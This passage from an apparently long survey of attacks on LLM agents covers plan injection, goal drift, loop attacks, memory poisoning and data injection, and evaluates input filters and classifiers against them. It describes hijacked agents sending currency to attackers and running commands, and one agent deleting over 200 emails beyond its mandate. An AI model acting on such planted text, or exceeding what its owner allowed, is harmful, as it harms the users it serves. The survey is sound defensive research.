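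The false claims could have reached the report because the agent chose the wrong subtasks or because it read more false documents. To separate these causes, the researchers saved the subtask lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then repeated the searches for each list, with either one or five planted documents available.

| Subtask list taken from a run with | One planted document during the searches | Five planted documents during the searches |
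|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

When the subtask list came from a run with only one false document, adding more false documents made no difference to the score. Swapping in the list from the run with more false documents raised the score by 8.7 points, even without the extra documents. Because the researchers changed one thing at a time, this is good evidence that much of the damage comes through the plan. The absolute scores are less reliable. The researchers chose the scoring weights themselves, and they added the planted documents directly to the search results, so the documents did not have to get past a real search engine's ranking or spam filters.

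As a remedy, they showed the agent the original question again each time it wrote new subtasks. On a subset of ten questions, this cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. Report quality also rose from 0.50 to 0.62 on a standard measure, presumably because the agent stayed on topic. Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could partly get around this defense by wording the planted documents to match the user's question.

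False subgoals may enter a plan more easily when the user's request is vague. Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, placed misleading text in the planner's context before it wrote a plan. On the model Qwen-Plus, attacks succeeded 81% of the time for financial reports and 44% for travel plans with set destinations, dates and budgets. This agrees with the gap between opinion and factual tasks in the study of Agent-E. However, Wang counted an attack as successful only if a reviewing model in the same system detected that the plan had moved away from the user's goal, so the difference may simply reflect how easily the reviewer could detect false steps in each task. On GPT-4o, the reviewer detected almost nothing, although outside judges found that the plans had moved away from the user's goal.

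### Gradual drift

OWASP's first scenario, gradual plan injection, makes an agent drift from its goal. Such drift is hard to catch as it happens, according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and a check at the end may find it only after the agent has done most of the work.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold over many steps. In one kind, called objective drifting, a shopping agent has instructions to prefer cheaper products, but the product descriptions and search results it reads gradually push it towards something else, such as a particular brand. In another, the attacker wants the agent to do a harmful task alongside the user's. The paper tested this second kind both with a single planted message and with a series of planted texts that led from the user's task to the attacker's.

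| Model | Gradual drift | Extra task, single message | Extra task, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 resisted nearly all the single messages, but gradual drift succeeded against it about three times in four. Testing it only with single planted commands would have made it look much safer than it was. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to single messages than to gradual drift, so a model's score on one kind of attack is a poor guide to its score on the other. Choosing the wrong brand is also a milder outcome than most of the extra tasks, so a model may be less likely to resist it.

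The comparison between one message and several is not quite fair, because the single message followed a fixed pattern while the multi-step attacker rewrote its text in response to the agent. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of steps and the amount of rewriting separately on GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen-3. Adding steps raised the attacker's success more than extra rewriting did.

They also tried repeating the user's request at every step, which resembles the remedy in *FORGE*. On GPT-5.1, this cut the success rate of gradual drift from 73.7% to 31.0% but barely affected that of the multi-step extra task (21.5% to 20.8%). The likely reason is that drift replaces the user's goal, so the reminder conflicts with the attack, whereas an agent given an extra task can follow the reminder and still do what the attacker wants.

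### Listing who can write to the plan

A defence that works well on web content may do badly on plans. *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks at four stages: the user's query, the agent's plan, its action and the tool result. Two existing systems that check agents, GuardAgent and AGrail, let 54 to 63% of attacks succeed at the plan stage but only 10 to 19% at the tool-result stage. *Spider-Sense* designed the test to show off its own defence and ran the agents on older models, but the gap between the stages is large. A defender therefore needs to know every route by which text can reach the plan, and who can write to each one.

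One easily overlooked route into the plan is the description a planner reads of each agent it can assign work to. Outside companies often write these descriptions. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, write planning as $\pi = p(x, D)$, where the planner $p$ produces a plan $\pi$ from the user's request $x$ and the set of descriptions $D$. The descriptions are in place before any request arrives, so one bad description can affect every later task. When the researchers changed only one description, success on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, fell from 84.31% to 37.25% in the worst case.

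This could happen even when the planner gave the misdescribed agent no work, because the description changed the subtasks that the other agents received. The description need not contain any false statement, which makes it hard for a filter to recognise. It may not look unusual either, since at least 23% of 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces included material unrelated to what the agent does, its inputs and outputs, or when it can be used. Removing such material before the planner saw it brought performance back close to normal.

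*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a test in which text planted in a file's metadata made an agent reverse the condition in a database search. The agent returned the wrong records and reported success. Plans may also be stored in ordinary files, where anyone with edit access can change what the planner reads. *SemaClaw* (2026), for example, describes agents that load their context from files such as Plan.md, which holds the task plan, and RULES.md, which sets limits on behaviour.

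For the lasagne assistant, the list might look like this:

| Where text can reach the plan | Who can write there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | A recipe copied from a blog |
| Tool results | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or edit a shared document | The recipe page |
| Tool descriptions and file metadata | The tool's developer and whoever runs its server | The description of a tool that converts units |
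| Descriptions of other agents | The company or person offering the agent | The profile of a grocery-ordering agent |
| Stored plans and instruction files | The agent, the user, and any person or program with access to the storage | The saved three-step plan |
| Handoffs between agents | The agent that sends the message, and the authors of whatever it has read | Another agent's summary of the recipe |

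The middle column has to include people with indirect write access. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) points out that a malicious page can affect agents that never open it, through the summaries and subtasks they receive from an agent that did. Outsiders can also write to an agent's storage through indirect memory injection. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), an email led an agent running on GPT-5.4 to save the attacker's text in its lasting profile of the user. If the lasagne assistant can update its saved plan after reading a recipe page, the page's author belongs in the row for stored plans as well as the row for tool results.

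## Protecting reflection loops and stored memory

When an agent reviews its own work, its verdict joins the context like any other thought. After scaling the recipe, the lasagne assistant may write that the quantities are right and then treat them as settled. Some agents also save what they have learned, so a note that a certain site's recipes serve four can reappear in a different task weeks later. If outside text shaped the verdict or the note, the agent later reads it in its own words, without the surrounding web page that might have raised suspicion.

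A false verdict that the task is unfinished can keep the agent reviewing and repeating its work until it does nothing useful, as in OWASP's reflection loop trap. If the agent stores a false lesson in memory, it may later apply that lesson to a request from someone who had no contact with the attacker.

### Agents that never finish

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how easily an attacker can get an agent stuck. They ran 144 test cases in which a language model simulated the agent's tools, and added text to the user's request that made the agent repeat itself. The task failure rate rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

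These attacks were in the user's own request, and an outsider would have had less success. Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one for email and one for data files. Loop attacks in the user's request succeeded 90% of the time on the email agent and 85% on the data agent. They succeeded only 20% of the time from an incoming email, and never from a data file. The researchers counted failures using each agent's own judgement of whether it had solved the task, and checked a sample by hand. This measure may be unreliable, because the attacks could also affect the agent's judgement.

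One defence has the model examine each instruction before acting on it and say whether it could be harmful or break a policy. In testing, the model flagged every attempt to steal data but none of the loop attacks. When asked to look for deliberate malfunction instead, it flagged 20% of the loop attacks, but its detection of data theft fell to 69%. Loop attacks are hard to detect by looking for harm because repeating a harmless action breaks no obvious rule.

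*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same harm on eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, with the planted text in material the agent retrieved. Under attack, agents took an average of 3.57 times their normal number of steps, and 25 times in the worst case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average (2.49) and Gemini 3 Pro the highest (4.31), above the much weaker GPT-4o-mini (3.87).

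In most commercial agents, the model that has just read the outside material also decides when the task is finished. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, resisted the attack better than open-ended ones, where more research can always seem worthwhile. On average, attacked tasks took three or four times as long as they should have, although Xu and colleagues describe the loops as unbounded. Their attacker had up to 20 rounds, with several tries in each, to find text that worked on a given model and task.

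A cap on review rounds, total steps or spending limits how much an attack can waste, but it doesn't get the task done. The agents in *Breaking Agents* already had a maximum number of steps, and the attacker's goal was a loop that ran until it hit that maximum. A cap also stops some legitimate tasks. If a task normally takes 10 steps and an attack stretches it to 36, a cap of 20 stops the attack partway, but it also stops a harder task that needs 25. Neither study measured how many legitimate tasks a given cap would cut short.

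Xu and colleagues suggest having a separate module check progress against objective criteria, though they have not tested this against an attacker who knows about it. For the lasagne assistant, a simple program could check that the list includes a quantity for every ingredient in the recipe, but open-ended tasks rarely have such a test.

### Agents that learn the wrong rule

Many agents keep records of past tasks and use the most similar ones as worked examples. For a new query $q$, the model reads

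$$\{(q_1, R_1), \ldots, (q_k, R_k), q\}$$

where each $q_i$ is an earlier query and $R_i$ is the reasoning the agent wrote for it. The model tends to imitate the examples, which is useful when they are sound.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can plant false examples in an agent's memory without access to the storage. Their attack, MINJA, leads the agent to write the false records itself while it answers the attacker's queries. A finished record pairs a normal question about one patient with reasoning that treats another patient's file as the right one. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the record and may reason the same way.

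| Task and what the attacker swapped | Model | Attack queries that produced a false record | Later queries answered with the false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, answers | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
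| Multiple-choice questions, answers | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Performance on unrelated queries fell by less than two percentage points in the medical and shopping tasks, so an operator who watches only average accuracy would probably miss the attack. Performance fell by 10 points on the multiple-choice questions.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The memory started empty or nearly empty, and the attacker typically submitted 15 queries alongside only 50 ordinary ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 in a smaller test, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate for swapping products hardly changed (98.9% to 97.8%). A large memory may therefore weaken some attacks, but a defender can't rely on it.

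In *Breaking Agents*, by contrast, false memories had no effect. Those agents seemed to ignore their memory unless a task required it, whereas MINJA's targets retrieved examples for every query. The way an agent's software uses memory may explain much of the difference in results.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and platforms. The researchers planted a false record through Discord, and when a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the test currency to the researchers' address. Marking outside content as data had stopped an earlier, simpler attack, but the false record reached the model as part of the agent's own history.

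The researchers then built a larger test with 135 multi-step financial tasks. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of four models, attacks through tool output almost never worked, while attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. They placed the false memories directly in the prompt, so 55.1% is the success rate after an attacker has already altered the memory.

Training helped much more than warnings in the prompt. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on financial tasks that included false memories, and the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. They tested only single-step tasks and the kind of attack the model had trained on, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

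An agent's memory can also fail without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an email agent whose software shortened its context, which removed the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

### Labelling where a memory came from

Checking queries for suspicious content is a weak defence for memory. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any query that might carry a risk. On one medical dataset, it caught 91% of the attack queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On the shopping agent, it flagged no harmless queries but caught only 39% of the attack queries. When they asked it a question written specifically for the medical attack, it caught nearly all of the medical attack queries but none of those aimed at the other two agents.

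A false memory may contain nothing suspicious. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 plain false statements to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of its contents, and accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. A four-stage content filter blocked none of them. The filter would need the correct number of playlists a user has, for example, to detect a false statement about it.

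A provenance label records where an entry came from, which the software can know without judging whether the entry is true. Karunanidhi's system used the label when choosing which memories to show the model. Leaving out some smaller terms, it ranked each memory by

$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_t \cdot \text{trust}$$

where similarity is closeness to the question and the weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set the balance. Trusted entries scored 0.7 higher on trust than untrusted ones. A trusted memory therefore stays ahead only while the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is below $0.7\,w_t / w_s$. With the default weights this limit was 0.175, and the false memories, worded like the expected questions, had an advantage of 0.32. A higher trust weight raised the limit to 0.544.

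| Contents of the memory | Accuracy ignoring labels | Default trust weight | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories are the only untrusted entries | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories among many harmless untrusted entries | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the right answers are untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The default setting did almost nothing, and the higher one hid genuine information whenever it came from an untrusted source. The 70% figure also makes the defence look better than it is, because the ranking removed harmless distractions along with the false memories. For the lasagne assistant, a penalty this strong could hide the recipe, which comes from a web page. Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted sources, but has not built one. The system was the author's own product, which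 makes the poor results more believable.

Labels also need to stay attached when the agent saves its own summary of a web page. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks that used such summaries succeeded up to 93% of the time on small open models. When the platform kept its own record of each memory's source and checked it before allowing risky actions, none of the attacks led to an unauthorised action. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that software must set the label permanently when it first writes the memory, and that a summary should inherit the label of its least trusted source.

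The effect of memory defences on ordinary use is less clear. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on ordinary conversations with no attacks. A model that checked memories as the agent retrieved them withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a blind review found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled decisions to withhold. Accuracy did not measurably change, and the check used 3% more tokens. The provenance check never blocked anything because every message in the test counted as coming from the user, so the study did not measure that check's drawbacks when memories come from mixed sources.

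### Separating users and detecting tampering

MINJA and the ElizaOS attack both needed a memory that several people shared. Giving each user a separate memory would block attacks that rely on sharing, but agents could no longer learn from one user's tasks how to help another. Dong and colleagues discuss separation and limits on how fast a user can submit queries, but tested neither. They point out that an attacker could get around such defenses by taking over a victim's account or spreading queries over several accounts. Separation also wouldn't protect against a malicious email that the user's own agent reads and saves.

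An integrity check detects whether stored text has changed since the agent's software wrote it, usually with a cryptographic signature. It would catch a direct edit to a stored plan. Patlan and colleagues recommend integrity checks on stored context but did not test any. A signature would not have stopped their Discord attack or MINJA, because the agent's own software saved the false records and would have signed them. If an agent revises its plan after each subtask, its software must sign every revision, and it would also sign one prompted by a malicious page.

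*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tests a related check on the user's messages. The software refuses to let the agent take a consequential action unless it has the complete messages, in their original order and without repeats. This addresses the kind of loss that led to the deleted emails, but it doesn't verify a stored plan, which the model wrote.

### Expiry and rollback

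Marking a memory as out of date helps only if the software acts on the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement, then had agents make a decision that depended on which policy they followed. Two systems marked the old policy as revoked but still returned it, ranked above the new one. One did this by default, and the other did it after the researchers changed a setting.

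With those two systems, agents took the unsafe action that the old policy allowed in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was current. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero. A defender who has found and revoked a planted memory depends on the same filter, although these tests did not involve an attacker.

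The filter can act only on entries marked as revoked. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as plain text and left the five systems to notice the change themselves, three recorded no revocations in nine scenarios, and the other two recorded four and six. A tool that looked for contradictions between entries could work without marks, but in one configuration it also withheld 6 of 24 current facts.

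Letting memories fade with age protects less well against a deliberate attack. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim's query, though they did not test this.

Rollback means returning the memory to an earlier, clean state. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that rollback depends on details saved with each entry, such as its source and version. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), for example, describes a system that records which agent created each memory and every later change, so an operator can isolate everything a given agent wrote. Karunanidhi could restore the test memory exactly because the software had listed every false entry it added. After a real attack, the defender has no such list, and the agent may already have copied the false entry into later summaries. Deleting the original would leave those copies in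 place, unless their labels identify it as their source.

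## Filtering what the agent reads

An input filter is a rule or model that screens text before the agent reads it. It can keep out false text, which is hard to remove once the agent has stored it. Filters are popular because a developer can add one without changing the agent or its model.

### Four kinds of filter

Pattern rules compare text with a list of suspicious phrases, which is fast and takes little compute. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of more than 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases. Running trained models on that many pages would have taken too much compute. But such phrases only roughly separate attacks from ordinary text. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of artificial agent runs with and without attacks, at least one of 26 listed terms appeared in 71% of attacked runs and 23.9% of harmless ones. About a fifth of the attacked runs contained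 no listed term, no outside recipient and no outside web address, so a rule based on those cues would have missed them.

Trained classifiers are small language models that learn from texts labelled as harmless or malicious. They give each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software flags anything above a chosen threshold. They are small enough to run on every tool result, but most receive only the text, without the user's request.

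Another option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a piece of text contains instructions for the agent. The prompt can include the user's request, so the model can also check whether the instructions fit the task. This resembles using a second model to check the agent's planned actions, except that the model checks text the agent is about to read.

Parsers extract the data a task needs and discard the rest without checking whether it is malicious. For the lasagne assistant, a parser would keep the ingredients, quantities and number of servings, and discard a planted remark about a grocery app along with the rest of the page.

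### Placement, threshold and response

Most filters screen each tool result before the agent reads it. This covers web pages, emails and files, but text also reaches agents through saved memories, stored plans and descriptions of other agents. A filter that screens memories only when the agent saves them will miss anything an attacker writes directly into storage. Screening memories again on retrieval covers that text too, but adds a check to every retrieval.

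Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, and sometimes no threshold separates the two. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a banking task in which a tool returned a short message confirming a password change. PIGuard, a classifier often included in comparisons, gave this message a score of 1.00, so a threshold high enough to allow it would allow almost everything else too.

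When a filter flags something, the software can block the whole result, strip out the suspicious part or pass everything on with a warning. Blocking is the safest response to a real attack, but after a false alarm it may prevent the agent from finishing the task. Stripping keeps the rest of the page, though it can remove something the agent needs. A warning does the least damage after a false alarm, but it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. In one example from Ye and colleagues' agent experiment, the user told the agent to beware of malicious commands in the page, but forged reasoning still led the agent to upload the secret file.

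### Fifteen classifiers on tool results

Published scores for classifiers mostly come from prompts and documents, which look quite different from the records and confirmations that tools return. Liu therefore tested 15 classifiers on tool results from two sets of agent tasks: AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and Slack, and τ-bench, which covers customer service. To get results that were certainly harmless, Liu ran each task's correct tool calls with no language model and no attack. Liu then ran the same calls with attacks added and labelled any result that differed from the clean version as injected. A third set, BIPIA, has attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

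The table shows five of the classifiers. The first two columns of figures use each classifier's default threshold on AgentDojo. For each of the other three columns, Liu set the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on that column's dataset.

| Classifier | Harmless results flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
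| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Horizon-Labs is the best evidence that a classifier can be useful, because it caught most attacks on both sets of agent tasks and raised almost no false alarms. A good score on one benchmark can still be misleading. A team choosing by BIPIA results would have picked PIGuard, which would have caught only about 1 in 50 attacks on AgentDojo at the same false positive rate.

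Liu measured how well one ranking predicts another with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings by attacks caught, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two sets of agent tasks. For rankings by false positives on the agent tasks, it was 0.67. A team can therefore learn something about false positives from another team's tests, but much less about detection.

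Training data seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training set and 55.8% of those that weren't, so training on the wording didn't help when the attacks appeared in a different context. Horizon-Labs had trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the three test sets.

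Liu also gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result. The models caught 54 to 78% of attacks on the agent tasks, fewer than the best classifiers, and at most 15% on BIPIA. Giving a filter the request therefore does not guarantee that it will catch more attacks, though these models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a current large model may do better.

These detection rates are upper bounds. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless results used to measure false positives, which isn't possible in a real deployment, and none of the attacks was adapted to the classifier it was tested against.

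### When attacks are rare

In the earlier recipe-page example, most alarms were false because few pages contained an injected step. As attacks get rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose an agent service handles 100,000 tool results, of which 10 contain injected text. Its filter has 90% recall, meaning it catches 90% of injections, and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 9 of the 10 injections and raises about 1,000 false alarms.

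Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of items that are attacks, TPR is the recall and FPR is the false positive rate. In the example, $\pi$ is 0.0001 and the precision is 0.9%, or one real alarm in 112. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, finding nine attacks takes about 34 hours. Better recall would barely help, since a filter that caught every attack at the same false positive rate would find only one more. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless results.

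Liu's tests are too small to show whether any classifier is that good. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless results on AgentDojo, but a classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.9% would do the same about one time in twenty. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,533 on τ-bench, but its true rate could still be about 0.2%.

Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect on detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls after the run ends. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attack above a random harmless run 87.9% of the time. But when attacks were 2% of runs, only 7.6% of its alarms were real, with a range of 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless runs were difficult cases. In the 11 published evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, so those results are a poor guide to how many alarms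 would be real in practice.

Blocking flagged results automatically saves the reviewers' time, but users then suffer the effects of false alarms. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of results the agent reads during a task. At a 1% false positive rate, an agent that reads 40 harmless tool results has a 33% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, assuming that the errors are independent.

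### Do filters react to surface cues?

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to resist an injection. It can recognise that the text came from a tool, which works however the text is worded, or it can recognise a familiar kind of attack, which fails when the attack is new. They argue that current defences mostly recognise familiar attacks, and they cite *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models rely on shallow cues such as particular words.

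In a narrower test, Li and colleagues gave five filters 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, then removed those words and tested the filters again.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged, with trigger words | Harmless prompts flagged, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
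| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and more than half of ProtectAI v2's. They explain little for the other three filters, which flagged about half or more of the prompts with or without them. Li and colleagues describe the drop as sharp across these filters, but that description fits only the first two. Liu left FMOPS and Deepset out of the main comparison because they flagged every harmless passage from a set of software documentation.

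*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a false positive from a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word. The classifier gave a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking a 0.85 probability of being an attack. The researchers inspected the weights and found that words common in security discussions were raising the scores. Their larger classifiers made similar mistakes but could not be inspected in the same way.

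All of this concerns harmless text that a filter wrongly flags. Li and colleagues' word-removal test included no attacks, so it can't show that an attack without the usual words gets through. Liu's results are better evidence on that point. They suggest that filters often respond to the overall form of the input, since PIGuard didn't benefit from having seen an attack's exact wording.

### Why injected steps get through

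Injected steps often contain no command, so a filter that looks for instructions will often miss them. A filter sensitive enough to flag ordinary statements about progress will also flag a lot of legitimate text, because project documents, emails and support tickets are full of such statements.

Whether a step is harmful can also depend on the task. Recommending a grocery app is useful if the user asked where to buy the ingredients, but intrusive if they asked only for a shopping list. Most classifiers give the text the same score in both cases because they don't take the user's request as input. Sheltron was the only one of the 15 classifiers that could accept the request, and when Liu included it, false positives on AgentDojo rose from 10.6% to 26%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the increase may be due more to a lack of suitable training than to a flaw in the idea.

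In gradual attacks, such as the one that steered *AgentLAB*'s shopping agents towards a brand, each fragment can pass for ordinary marketing. A filter that scores one result at a time has no record of where the earlier results were pushing the agent.

Some injected steps never pass through the filter, such as those an attacker writes directly into a stored plan. With indirect memory injection, the filter can catch the injected text only before the agent rewrites it as its own memory.

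### False data instead of instructions

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a filter on planted text that contains no commands. In agent data injection, the planted text passes for trustworthy data, such as an email sender's name, a comment's author or the record of an earlier tool call. The agent still does what the user asked, but with false information.

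Choi and colleagues write the agent's input as instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. The attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves as though $D_A$ belonged to $I$. In data injection, it behaves as though $D_A$ belonged to the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

The attack works because tools return trusted and untrusted data together, with punctuation or layout marking where one item ends and the next begins. An ordinary program reads those marks exactly, but a language model estimates the boundaries and can be wrong. On six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attack succeeded 31.3 to 43.3% of the time with JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33.3 to 100% with descriptions of web pages.

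Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on commercial products. Browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, clicked a button the attacker chose after reading a product review. Coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, ran a command because a stranger's comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer. In a third case, agents approved a proposed code change without reading the code, after the change's description included a false record that they had already read it. That record is an injected step in the strict sense, because it reports a check that never happened. The coding agents asked the user for approval first, but the reasons they showed were based on the same false data. Choi and colleagues reported the problems to the companies before submitting the paper, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them.

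To compare defences, they ran 108 data injections and 935 ordinary injections against an AgentDojo agent using GPT-5.2. Ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without an added defence, far less often than data injections.

| Defence added | Success rate of data injection |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Input filter (Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks actions against the request | 45.4% |
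| Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model for reading untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Rules limiting tool calls | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 data injections, compared with 326 of the 935 ordinary injections (34.9%). The filter therefore detected only a kind of attack that the model already resisted without it. Strict tracking stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With random codes, the agent still completed 83.3% of tasks, because the codes only make it harder for an outsider to imitate a trusted field. They didn't help when the agent added up a whole list that included a false entry.

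In the tests on JSON data, stripping out suspicious punctuation cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

The agent results come from one model and from attacks that the researchers designed themselves, assuming that the attacker knows the data format. Choi and colleagues suggest training filters on examples of data injection but have not tested this. The zero result therefore applies to one current filter and doesn't prove that filters can't learn to spot false data.

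### Keeping only what the task needs

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, built a parsing filter. Before each tool call, the system prompts a language model to describe the expected data, including its format and any limits on its values, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that meets this description and passes it to the agent.

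This doesn't work well when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email to summarise. A second component therefore shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system treats the text as suspicious and removes the part that prompted the call.

Yu and colleagues tested both components together on AgentDojo with three open models. They report an average attack success rate below 1%, compared with 8 to 10% without a defence. Those averages include a condition with no attack, where success is zero by definition, so the results for the strongest attack are more informative.

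| Model and defence | Strongest attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no defence | 26.5% | 61.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, classifier | 4.1% | 39.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, parsing and tool-call check | 0.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no defence | 22.2% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, classifier | 5.3% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, parsing and tool-call check | 0.0% | 28.9% |
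| Qwen3-32B, no defence | 29.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, classifier | 6.3% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, parsing and tool-call check | 0.1% | 45.4% |

Attacks fall sharply and consistently, but so does the amount of useful work completed. The classifier here, ProtectAI v2, reduced useful work even more on two of the models, as its false alarms in Liu's tests would suggest. Parsing alone is a better compromise on the strongest model, Qwen3-32B. When that model could read the whole conversation while parsing, it completed 72.2% of ordinary tasks, and average attack success was 0.7%. The two weaker models did worse when they had the whole conversation, so the benefit depends on how well the model understands what the task needs.

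The attacks were three fixed types of planted command, and none targeted the parser, which is a language model reading untrusted text. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a false value inside a permitted call. If a page gives the wrong email address for a doctor, the method misses it because the address has the right format and the agent was going to send a payment anyway. Agent data injection relies on the same weakness, so a parser can remove an extra step from the lasagne recipe but can't tell that someone has changed a quantity.

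### Cleaning only the first result

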